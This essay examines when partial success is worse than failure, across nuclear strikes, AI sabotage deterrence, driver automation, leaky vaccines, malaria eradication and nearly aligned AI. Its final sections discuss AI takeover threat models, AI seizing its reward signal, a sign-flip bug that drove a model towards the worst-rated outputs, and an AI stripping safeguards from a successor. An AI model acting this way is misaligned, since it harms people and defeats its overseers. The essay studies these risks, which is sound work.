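Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled data on cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies were far apart. The period before a programme produces a weapon is therefore much more dangerous for some countries than for others. Britain, France and India all acquired nuclear weapons without anyone bombing their facilities. The study explains which countries become targets, but it doesn't measure how much worse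 off an attack leaves a country than a programme that came to nothing. Individual cases are more useful for that.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's French-supplied Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq lost the reactor and several lives, which was only somewhat worse than if the reactor had never worked. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) argues that the raid led Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons programme, which lasted until after the 1991 Gulf War. The greater loss may have come in 2003. Iraq's earlier progress made American and British claims about hidden weapons easier to believe, and the invasion that followed destroyed the government. But the invaders had other motives, and the claims also concerned chemical and biological weapons, so the nuclear programme accounts for at most part of the loss.

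In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syria didn't retaliate, cleared the site and is not known to have rebuilt it. It lost the money it had spent and the secrecy of the project, which is about what it would have lost if the reactor had never worked, so its payoff looks all-or-nothing.

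The United States considered bombing North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1994, but negotiated a freeze of the nuclear programme instead. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and nobody has attacked its nuclear sites. Its artillery could already do enormous damage to Seoul, so a preventive war would have been very destructive even before the test. The programme brought sanctions and isolation, but North Korea got through the period when it was developing a weapon and did not yet have one. Its case therefore does not support the idea that partial success is the worst outcome.

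Iran enriched uranium for years without building a weapon. By June 2025 it held about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, according to the IAEA. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, along with missile sites and military commanders. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iranian authorities reported more than 1,000 deaths. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. United Nations sanctions came back into force that September.

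Iran is the best evidence of the four that partial success can be worse than failure. If its centrifuges had never worked, Israel and the United States would have had no enrichment plants worth bombing. But Israel had other reasons to fight Iran, including its missiles and its support for armed groups across the region, so some conflict might have come anyway. Iran had also gained something from its half-finished programme in 2015, when it accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief.

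### When being close to a weapon helps

Iran's gain in 2015 fits a rival theory that the ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly is useful in itself. Fuhrmann (2024), in *Influence without Arms*, argues that this ability, known as *nuclear latency*, can deter attacks under some conditions, because an enemy knows that its target could respond by arming. A country that stops there also avoids much of the cost of actual weapons. If that is right, partial progress may increase a country's payoff at the stage where the window argument predicts a decrease.

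Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, finds that countries that use their nuclear technology to extract concessions do best with an intermediate amount. They need enough to make the threat to build a weapon credible, but not so much that nobody believes their promise to stop.

Japan is the usual example of safe latency. It has advanced nuclear industry and a large stock of separated plutonium, and no rival has bombed its facilities. But it also has an alliance with the United States and has accepted international inspection for decades, so it is hard to say how much of its safety comes from latency. The same technical result can therefore have a good payoff for one country and a terrible one for another, depending on what its rivals think it intends and what an attack would cost them. (Hiding a programme or giving it up would change both.)

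### Sabotage of a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) extends the logic of preventive attack to artificial intelligence. It argues that a state with sole control of a vastly superhuman AI could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to either result. They could begin with spying and cyberattacks on the computers that train the system, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every major power expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

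Like a nuclear programme, an AI project is both threatening and exposed when it is partly complete. A project far from success isn't worth attacking, and a finished system might make attack impossible. If an opponent responds with a cyberattack that ruins a training run, the developer loses money and time, as in an ordinary failure. Partial success would be worse than failure only if the response went further, to missiles or a wider war.

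One major objection, raised by Arnold (2025) in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, is that intelligence agencies might miss a decisive advance or believe in one that hasn't happened. A large reactor is hard to mistake for anything else, but an improvement in an algorithm may leave no visible trace, and ordinary commercial data centres look much like the ones a rival would fear. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this uncertainty produces war.

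Sabotage may also achieve too little. A developer can keep copies of a system and move the work elsewhere, as Iraq did after Osirak, so one attack might delay a project by only months. Repeated or heavier attacks would delay it longer, but bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state risks the catastrophe the threat is supposed to prevent, and a rival may doubt that anyone would carry it out. Mutual assured destruction is more credible because a country need only respond after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's project will become.

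A nearly successful bid for AI dominance might leave a state worse off than a failed one, but so far the argument for this rests on analogy. There is no AI case comparable to Iran's from which to estimate the loss.

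## Partial success that displaces a working safeguard: driver assistance, vaccines and disease eradication

A half-working technology can also do harm without provoking an opponent. It may weaken something that already protects people, such as a driver's attention, without fully replacing it. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general theory of this problem, the *theory of the second best*. An economy must meet several conditions to reach its best possible state. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if it can't meet one, meeting more of the others may make the result worse.

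### Why half a reform can be worse than none

Suppose one company sells all the paint in a country. The value of an extra tin to buyers starts at 100 and falls by 1 with each tin sold. Every tin costs 20 to make and does 30 of damage to a river, which the company doesn't pay for. To sell more, the company has to lower its price on every tin, so it makes the most profit by selling 40. Competing companies would drive the price down to 20 and sell 80. The best number for society is 50, because the last tin is then worth 50 to buyers, which equals its production cost plus the damage it does.

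| Policy | Tins sold | Total benefit after costs and damage |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 1,200 |
| Break up the monopoly | 80 | 800 |
| Tax the damage | 25 | 938 |
| Do both | 50 | 1,250 |

The monopoly keeps sales too low and the free pollution pushes them too high, so the two faults nearly cancel out. Removing only one leaves nothing to offset the other. The payoff is non-monotone because either reform alone is worse than none, while both together are best.

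*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states the general result that when an economy breaks two or more of the conditions, fixing one is not guaranteed to help, and breaking another might even be an improvement. It also criticizes the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes". The criticism has some force, because the theorem establishes only that a partial fix may do harm, and only measurement can show whether it does in a given case. If each tin did 5 of damage instead of 30, breaking up the monopoly alone would raise the total benefit from 2,200 to 2,800.

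*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem applies well beyond economics, because its mathematics doesn't depend on the usual economic interpretation. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a limit. He finds it plausible that the attainable state closest to the ideal is also the best if we describe states of the world by the things we value for their own sake, and more of each is always better.

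Technical progress usually measures something other than what people value. Nearly everyone wants to arrive alive, but few people care about automated steering for its own sake. A car that does 95% of the driving is closer to the designer's goal than one that does none, but its passengers are not necessarily safer.

The question in each case below is whether partial success left people worse off than if nobody had tried, or only worse off than they had hoped. Not trying can stand in for failure because a failed attempt costs little compared with the effects at issue.

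### Drivers who stop watching

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. The driver's attention is the safeguard, and the system may weaken it by working well most of the time.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think human operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to those operators. The remaining work is often to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs.

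People are poorly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over when it fails. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display that rarely changes. Manual skills fade without practice, and operators need them most in an emergency. Operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. The system may also have compensated for a growing fault, hiding the problem until nobody could control it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most spending on training.

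Whether inattention outweighs the help depends on how quickly it grows. Suppose an unaided driver mishandles one dangerous situation in 1,000. If a system deals with a share *c* of these situations, it makes driving more dangerous overall only if the driver becomes more than 1/(1 − *c*) times as likely to mishandle the rest. For a system that deals with 90% of them, the driver would have to become more than ten times as likely to make a mistake. These invented figures show how a dip could arise:

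| Dangerous situations the system handles | Share of the rest that the driver mishandles | Accidents per 100,000 dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100 |
| 50% | 0.15% | 75 |
| 90% | 2% | 200 |
| 99% | 10% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 50% | 50 |
| All | – | 0 |

The system that handles 90% of situations doubles the number of accidents, and the one that handles 99% only returns it to the original level. But if drivers using the 90% system mishandled 0.5% of the remaining situations instead of 2%, there would be 50 accidents, half the original number.

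Laboratory research supports the two tendencies behind the table. Across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, people generally did better with more automation while it worked, and worse when it broke down and they had to take over. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average rank correlation with the degree of automation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown. The pattern was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. That suggests a collision warning is less risky in this respect than automatic steering, because the driver is still driving.

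Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks, and the results varied between experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. The experiments also don't establish the overall effect on safety, which depends on both how often breakdowns happen and how badly people handle them.

Studies of actual and simulated driving find a similar loss of attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when partial automation was on. Their mental workload didn't change significantly, so the system apparently didn't make driving feel easier on average.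 These are measures of attention, and drivers who look away more often may still crash less if the system prevents enough crashes.

### Why Google gave up on hand-over driving

Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, began with a system that needed a human driver. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how employees from outside the project tested it on their commutes in autumn 2012. They drove to the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention at all times and knew cameras were recording them.

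The volunteers said their journeys were less stressful and less tiring, but they soon stopped paying attention. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was going 65 mph. Waymo cites one study in which drivers took five to eight seconds to regain control, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds, long enough to travel more than a quarter of a mile at freeway speed. Even after regaining control, a driver might not understand the situation well enough to make the right decision.

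Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017 that the company had also seen test users asleep, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). He said it dropped the hand-over system a couple of days after the incident. The company decided to build only cars that could make a whole journey without human help. Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* dates the filmed tests to 2013, a year later than the company's account.

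Aiming beyond partial success, as Waymo did, makes sense for a developer who can fund a project heavily and expects partial success to be worse than failure. But the tests didn't establish that partial automation was less safe than ordinary driving. None of these accounts mentions a crash or compares the volunteers' safety with that of ordinary commuters. Waymo also says it made the change because a fully automated car can carry people who can't drive. And a company selling driverless cars benefits if people believe its competitors' partly automated cars are unsafe.

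Crash records are better evidence but hard to interpret. In 2025 the company's researchers published an analysis of 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that crashes causing serious injury or death were 85% less common than with human drivers in the same areas. The comparison comes from the company itself and covers only a few cities and too few miles to compare deaths alone, since a little over one American dies on the roads per 100 million miles driven. It is evidence that near-complete success is very good.

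Evidence about partial automation is weaker. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported little sign that partial automation prevents crashes. In October 2025 American regulators opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas whose driver-assistance system still requires supervision, after reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. Reports like these don't give a crash rate, because nobody has matched them to the miles driven with the system on and off. Drivers also tend to use these systems where driving is safest, particularly on freeways, so a lower crash rate with the system on could reflect safer roads rather than the system itself.

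On present evidence, partial automation is worse than its makers hoped, and drivers are less attentive when they use it. But there is no good evidence that it is worse than never having built it. If it prevents about as many crashes as it causes, the safety payoff from developing automation is all-or-nothing, and drivers also gain some comfort.

### Vaccines that let deadly strains spread

Vaccines can displace a natural safeguard against the deadliest strains of a virus. A strain that kills its host within days has little time to spread, so it tends to die out. A *sterilising* vaccine stops vaccinated hosts from passing on the infection and gives the virus no opportunity to evolve in them. A *leaky* vaccine prevents illness but not transmission, so it keeps hosts alive and infectious, and a strain that would have died with its host can go on spreading.

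Suppose a mild strain releases 10 units of virus a day for 60 days, or 600 in total. A deadly strain releases 30 a day but kills its host after five days, for a total of 150. A leaky vaccine that halves the daily amount and keeps every host alive for 60 days lowers the mild strain's total to 300 but raises the deadly strain's to 900, so the deadly strain now spreads better than the mild one.

*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea on Marek's disease, a herpesvirus disease of chickens. Infected birds shed the virus from their feathers, and others inhale it in dust. Every vaccine against the disease since the first, in 1970, has been leaky.

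In the first experiment, the researchers divided 200 chicks into ten groups of 20 and vaccinated half the groups at one day old. Eight days later they infected each bird with one of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Only a few vaccinated birds died. Vaccinated birds shed less virus at any given time than unvaccinated birds with the same strain, but they shed it for much longer. Vaccination therefore reduced the total amount shed of the mildest strain and increased that of the deadliest by several powers of ten.

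In a second experiment, Read and colleagues tested whether this virus infected other birds by housing groups of ten infected chickens with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with one of the two deadliest strains died before passing it to any of their companions. Vaccinated birds with the same strains lived for 30 days or more, and every companion caught the virus and died. With a third strain, which took only slightly longer to kill, all the companions died in both groups, although those housed with vaccinated birds caught it about nine days sooner.

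Vaccinating hens had a similar effect, because hens pass antibodies to their chicks. Chicks with these antibodies lived long enough to spread the deadliest strain to all their companions, whereas chicks without the antibodies infected none. In a final experiment with commercial chickens, even vaccinated companions caught this strain. They mostly survived and stayed infectious for about two weeks longer than unvaccinated companions.

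The experiments show that vaccination can keep very deadly strains in circulation. Read and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show vaccination created those strains. A more severe form of the disease had appeared by the 1950s, before any vaccine existed. Other changes in poultry farming, such as more crowding and shorter lives for the birds, could also favour deadlier strains. *Livestock disease resilience* notes that the virus repeatedly became more virulent soon after new vaccines came into use, but says direct evidence that vaccines drive this change is still lacking.

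Leaky vaccines can also protect unvaccinated birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* reports that vaccinated chickens can pass on a smaller dose of the virus. In its experiments, unvaccinated birds infected by vaccinated ones shed less virus and were less likely to fall ill. An unvaccinated bird may therefore be safer beside a vaccinated one if the strain would have spread anyway, but in more danger if the strain would otherwise have died out.

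Whether partial success is worse than failure depends on whose outcomes are counted. Read and colleagues report that vaccination has massively reduced the poultry industry's losses despite the virus's evolution, so farmers who vaccinate are better off than if nobody had developed a vaccine. Farmers who don't vaccinate may be worse off, because deaths from Marek's disease were fairly rare until the 1950s and today's strains can kill every unvaccinated bird in a flock. If vaccines are responsible for much of that change, partial success was worse than failure for farmers who don't vaccinate, although the vaccine's developers and most of their customers still gained from it.

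### Why human vaccines are probably different

Researchers have reasons to doubt that most human vaccines would have this effect. Read and colleagues write that most either block transmission, are not widely used or were introduced only recently, and that no human vaccine appears to have made a disease more virulent. That record is reassuring about established vaccines but less informative about new ones, and leaky vaccines for people are becoming more common.

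Death also limits the spread of most human diseases less than it limits the spread of Marek's disease. Suppose an illness kills one patient in 100, and death halves the time that patient is infectious. Preventing every death would lengthen the average infectious period by only about 0.5%, which gives deadlier strains almost no advantage. In the chickens, the deadliest strains killed every unvaccinated bird, so vaccination extended the infectious period from days to weeks.

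Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, re-examined the theory behind these fears. They point out that it relied heavily on one particular relationship between transmission, death and recovery, and left out some of the ways a pathogen could evolve. They also consider what besides death limits transmission, which could weaken the fears or strengthen them. Recovery ends most human infections whether or not the patient was in danger of dying, but feeling ill also keeps people at home, and a vaccine that only relieves symptoms could lead infectious people to return to work.

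*The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* notes that the prospect of leaky malaria vaccines inspired the original theory. Even for malaria, this kind of risk isn't enough to reject a vaccine, because the decision must also account for the lives it saves. Read and colleagues suggest adding measures that block transmission, such as better hygiene, when it is impossible to protect everyone. They don't recommend avoiding leaky vaccines.

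### When malaria came back

A campaign to eradicate a disease can also weaken the defences that control it. If the campaign nearly succeeds, governments have less reason to pay for surveillance, health workers lose practice in recognising cases, and people lose the partial immunity that comes from repeated infection. If the disease then returns, the population may be less prepared than it was before the campaign.

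The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s was meant to be short. Mosquitoes were already developing resistance to DDT, the main insecticide, so officials expected it to work for only a limited time. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) explains that countries were to spray houses for a few years until transmission stopped, then end the spraying and rely on surveillance to catch any remaining cases.

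Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, almost eliminated malaria. An epidemic in 1934–35 killed nearly 80,000 people there, and malaria still caused between 1.8 and 3.5 million cases a year in the following decade, according to *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024). Nationwide spraying with DDT cut cases to just over 1,000 in 1958. In 1963 there were only 17 cases, and 11 of those patients had caught the disease abroad.

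The government then stopped most of the spraying. Karunaweera and colleagues date this to April 1963, while other accounts give 1964. Malaria spread again from farming settlements and a gem-mining centre, and there were about 538,000 cases in 1969. Researchers found DDT-resistant mosquitoes in the country that year. Karunaweera and colleagues list several possible causes of the campaign's failure, including migration and infected people without symptoms, but say the exact reason is unclear because few records survive.

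This was a severe disappointment, but it was still better than never trying. The 1969 total was about a quarter of the two million cases that *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* gives as typical for 1948. The largest later epidemic, in 1987, had about 680,000 cases. Estimates for the 1967–68 epidemic go as high as 1.5 million, which is still below the earlier figure, and the population had grown in the meantime. (The methods of counting may have changed too, so these comparisons are rough.)

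The lives saved before the disease returned also count. At two million cases a year, there would have been 20 million cases from 1957 to 1966, but malaria was rare throughout. Some of the decline might have happened without DDT, but the gain is so large that the epidemic could cancel only a small part of it. Wisden and colleagues report just 58 deaths in the 1967–68 epidemic, which they attribute mainly to a less dangerous species of the malaria parasite.

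### Does malaria come back worse than before?

Sri Lanka was one of many countries where malaria returned. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Published accounts attributed 68 of them at least partly to weaker control programmes, and only 24 to drug or insecticide resistance. Programmes most often weakened because they lacked money. Cohen and colleagues explain this as a paradox of success, since governments and donors can easily overlook a disease in their budgets once it has become rare.

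The evidence about causes is limited. Only 45 of the 273 explanations that Cohen and colleagues collected came with detailed analysis, although weaker control was also the leading explanation among those 45. The review provides less evidence on whether the returns left people worse off than before, because it didn't compare their size and counted a slight increase and a huge epidemic as one event each.

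Cohen and colleagues do, however, distinguish *resurgence*, a return towards the level of malaria that local conditions would produce without control, from *rebound*, a hypothetical overshoot beyond that level in people who have lost their immunity. The test needs this distinction because resurgence prevents further gains but leaves the earlier ones intact, while a rebound could make the whole campaign harmful if it were large and lasted long enough.

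If control prevents nearly all cases for *T* years, and malaria then returns at *k* times its old level for *U* years before settling back, the campaign causes more cases than it prevents only when

(*k* − 1) × *U* > *T*

After ten good years, for example, malaria would have to run at three times its old level for more than five years. The same formula works for deaths. Because infection is more dangerous to someone without immunity, deaths could rise above their old level even if cases only returned to theirs.

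In most of the resurgences for which Cohen and colleagues give figures, malaria rose no higher than its old level. In Garki, Nigeria, an experimental programme cut the share of people infected from about 50% to below 5%, but it later returned to about 50%. In Zanzibar, the share fell from 76% in 1957 to below 5% in 1967. After the government suspended spraying, it rose to 54% on one of the main islands by 1973. In India, annual cases fell from an estimated 100 million in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965, then rose to 6 million in 1976.

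China is a possible exception. It reported 6.8 million cases in 1954, 1.58 million in 1959 and 10 million in 1960, after natural disasters. The 1960 total exceeded the 1954 level by 3.2 million, which is less than the 5.2 million drop between 1954 and 1959. The resurgence continued until 1970, but the disasters might have caused an epidemic even without an earlier campaign, so this is weak evidence that partial success was worse than failure.

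Malaria's return is also avoidable. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 50 programmes that eliminated the disease, and found that it resurged in only four of those places. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* adds that illness and deaths need not rise again where people have gained much better access to diagnosis and treatment, as long as that access continues.

A failed eradication campaign may still do lasting harm by making the best available insecticide less effective. When Sri Lanka brought back its spraying teams, mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, and the country switched to malathion in 1977. Mosquitoes then developed resistance to malathion, and officials stopped using it in 1993. A country that had never sprayed would still have had effective insecticides, but it would also have had the malaria cases that spraying prevented. The failure also did not rule out full success later.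 Sri Lanka eliminated malaria in 2012, 49 years after it first came within 17 cases of doing so, and the World Health Organization certified the country malaria-free in 2016.

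## Whether nearly aligned AI is worse than unaligned AI

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the goals its developers meant it to have. Many people who study AI risk expect that a very powerful system with unrelated goals would kill everyone because it had other uses for the planet. Their standard example is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Some writers think a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost the intended ones, could be worse. A system whose goals involve people might keep them alive, or create beings like them, and give them terrible lives.

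Nobody has built an AI powerful enough to test whether nearly aligned AI is worse than unaligned AI, so the arguments rest on thought experiments and simple models. For malaria campaigns and driver assistance, people can argue over case counts and crash reports.

The arguments also bear on two separate decisions. One is whether to do alignment research when somebody will build powerful AI regardless. If the research achieves nothing, people die just as they would have without it, so failure is about as bad as not doing the research, and only a near miss could make the research harmful. The other decision is whether to build powerful AI at all. Failure has so far meant a project that produces nothing that works, but an AI with alien goals works extremely well and kills everyone, which is far worse than not trying.

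### A flipped sign and a misunderstood request

Brian Tomasik describes two near misses on his website, Reducing Suffering. In the one he calls SignFlip, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values as a function *V*, which assigns higher numbers to better worlds, and tell it to maximise *V*. An error flips the sign, so the AI maximises −*V*. It fills every galaxy it can reach with torment and whatever else people consider evil. The more precisely *V* describes human values, the worse the result, because the AI can identify more exactly the world people would consider worst.

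In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI's definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects much less suffering per creature than in SignFlip, because this AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with stray bit flips, and separate teams could check each other's work for a wrong sign. But people do make such mistakes. In 2016 Charles Delavan, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, told a colleague that a hacker's email was "legitimate", but says he meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply would have protected the account, and Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm either.

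*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a closer example, from machine learning. While the researchers were training a language model on human ratings, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The model learned to write only sexually explicit passages, which the researchers had told raters to score very low. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. The damage was trivial, but the model approached the worst possible result by the raters' instructions, and it could do so only because the rest of the system worked.

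### Alignment research and the risk of a near miss

Tomasik draws a hump-shaped curve of near-miss risk against the amount of alignment research. The risk is close to zero with no research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so a little more research raises the risk before the peak and lowers it after. He doesn't say which side of the peak the field is on.

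The curve covers only near misses, and a rise in that risk can be worth accepting. Suppose extinction is worth 0, an aligned AI 100 and a near miss −200. If more research raises the chance of alignment from 5% to 15% and the chance of a near miss from 2% to 5%, it gains 10 points from alignment and loses 6 from near misses. If a near miss is worth −500, the loss is 15 points, which outweighs the gain, so the research does harm. Tomasik acknowledges that aligning AI has major benefits on many views of what is valuable. He would rather see more work on avoiding near misses than an increase or decrease in alignment research as a whole.

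He also offers a calculation about spreading concern for suffering, which is a different activity from alignment research. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Spreading this concern can prevent at most that millionth, but an AI that adopts the same values with the sign flipped would create the maximum. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, spreading the concern does more harm than good on average.

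That threshold is so low because the calculation counts only suffering. Someone who cared only about creating happiness would lose little from a flipped sign, because the default future contains little of the happiness that is possible. Someone who thought the best possible future was as good as the worst is bad would gain from promoting their values if full success was more likely than a flip. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and says he has no settled view. He suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least among people who can research such questions, but is less sure about explicitly building it into an AI.

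Tomasik doubts the central claim too. A paperclip AI might simulate people and animals in agony as part of a useful computation, and would have no reason to avoid doing so. An AI that got human values mostly right might at least avoid the worst kinds of pain. It might also misunderstand what makes a being conscious, and so create fewer beings who can suffer than an aligned AI would. He still worries about SignFlip and more realistic designs close to it, which could be so terrible that even a small chance of them outweighs these points.

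### Staying away from outcomes worse than extinction

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped set up, defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk that an AI produces an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival, holds that an AI's design should be far from any design that carries such a risk, so that no simple error could turn it into one.

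An AI that maximises *V* breaks this rule, because changing one sign would make it minimise *V*. It is also open to extortion. The most effective threat against it would be to create the worst possible world according to *V*, which makes that world more likely.

Developers could try to guard against a sign flip in the AI's goals with a decoy, telling it that the worst thing that can happen is for a piece of paper to exist with a certain meaningless code on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with those papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But nobody would make the papers unless the AI's goals had singled them out, so the AI would have a reason to remove the decoy from any successor it built, leaving the successor unprotected. A better decoy would be a harmless event that was going to happen at least once anyway, with just enough weight for the AI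 to make a small effort to prevent it.

Arbital proposes keeping full human values out of early systems. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects unless its operators had approved them. People labelling its training examples would mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad". If the sign of its objective flipped, the AI would have no information about which outcomes people consider worse than death, so it would have nothing worse than extinction to aim for.

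Developers can't keep this kind of distance from extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Outcomes worse than extinction seem to occupy a much smaller range of possibilities, so developers can stay far away from them.

The principle's drawback is that it rules out an early AI that learns human values in general, which is the most direct route to full success. The developer in the running example made a similar trade, giving up some chance of full success to turn partial successes into failures. Following the principle is worthwhile if near misses are bad enough and the simpler AI is still useful.

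Readers raised two problems in comments on the page. An AI that can't tell death from something worse won't choose death when those are the only options, and it would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die. It may also be impossible to teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they dislike, because learning that somebody values being free of pain involves comparing that with being in pain. A shared label hides some of this information, but an AI that learned enough from other sources might infer it.

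### How often people would survive a misaligned AI

The principle assumes that near misses worse than extinction are rare. Commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argued over whether some kinds might be common. One saw alignment as a peak with a "deep pit" around it, and expected that if humanity survives, the most likely result is a single dominant AI that is nearly aligned and causes a great deal of suffering.

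Another commenter thought that most failed attempts at alignment would leave nobody alive. A developer might reward an AI for satisfying people, and the AI might learn to keep the reward signal on by any means. Or some process inside the AI might develop goals of its own and take over. Neither AI's plans would be likely to include people, because "a person" is complicated to specify.

The first side replied that cases of extinction can't show what the surviving futures are like. The second side then used Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is aligned and *m* the chance that people survive if it isn't. If everybody survives an aligned AI, near misses make up this share of the futures with survivors:

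(1 − *a*)*m* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*m*)

The commenter thought that *m* was very low and *a* not that low, so most survivors would live under an aligned AI. The reply was that full alignment is extremely unlikely, but AI could be partly misaligned in many ways without killing everyone. An AI might keep people alive but deny them some important part of what they value, and losing just one or two such parts could make life bad.

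The commenters gave no figures. These invented ones show what they disagree about:

| Chance the AI is aligned | Chance of surviving a misaligned AI | Near misses as a share of futures with survivors | Overall chance of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| 1% | 5% | 83% | 5% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 20% |

Between the first row and the third, near misses rise from a tenth of the surviving futures to more than four fifths, mainly because the chance of success falls. The overall chance of a near miss hardly changes. A developer deciding whether to go ahead needs the last column, which depends mainly on *m*, and neither side had any measurement of *m*. Even a high *m* would not settle whether near misses are worse than extinction. A life without some important good can still be worth living, so near misses are worse than extinction only if most of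 these lives are worse than no life at all.

Yudkowsky has since addressed partial alignment on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* answers no, because a developer who knew how could in principle build in some tolerance for error and still get an excellent result. But it argues that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic, since an AI that behaves well 95% of the time now might bring disaster once it is far more powerful. This places partial alignment alongside failure, which makes the payoff close to all-or-nothing. It doesn't support the deep pit, because it doesn't claim that partial alignment is worse than failure.

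### When an imperfect measure of value does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when it is harmful to maximise a *proxy*, a simplified stand-in for what people value. He uses a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several features that matter, each with a lowest possible level, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. The proxy includes only some of these features. If an AI maximises the proxy as far as it can, every omitted feature ends at its lowest level, because as long as one is above that level, the AI can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

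In Neth's example, total value is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises happiness alone produces a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so the AI improves the world, but by much less than it could have.

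Two conditions separate these cases. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable world has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy is then disappointing, because it falls short of that world. *Actual Balance* holds if the present world has some omitted feature above its lowest level, and every achievable world with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The world that starts with 3 of each meets both conditions, and the one that starts with 2 of each meets only Minimal Balance.

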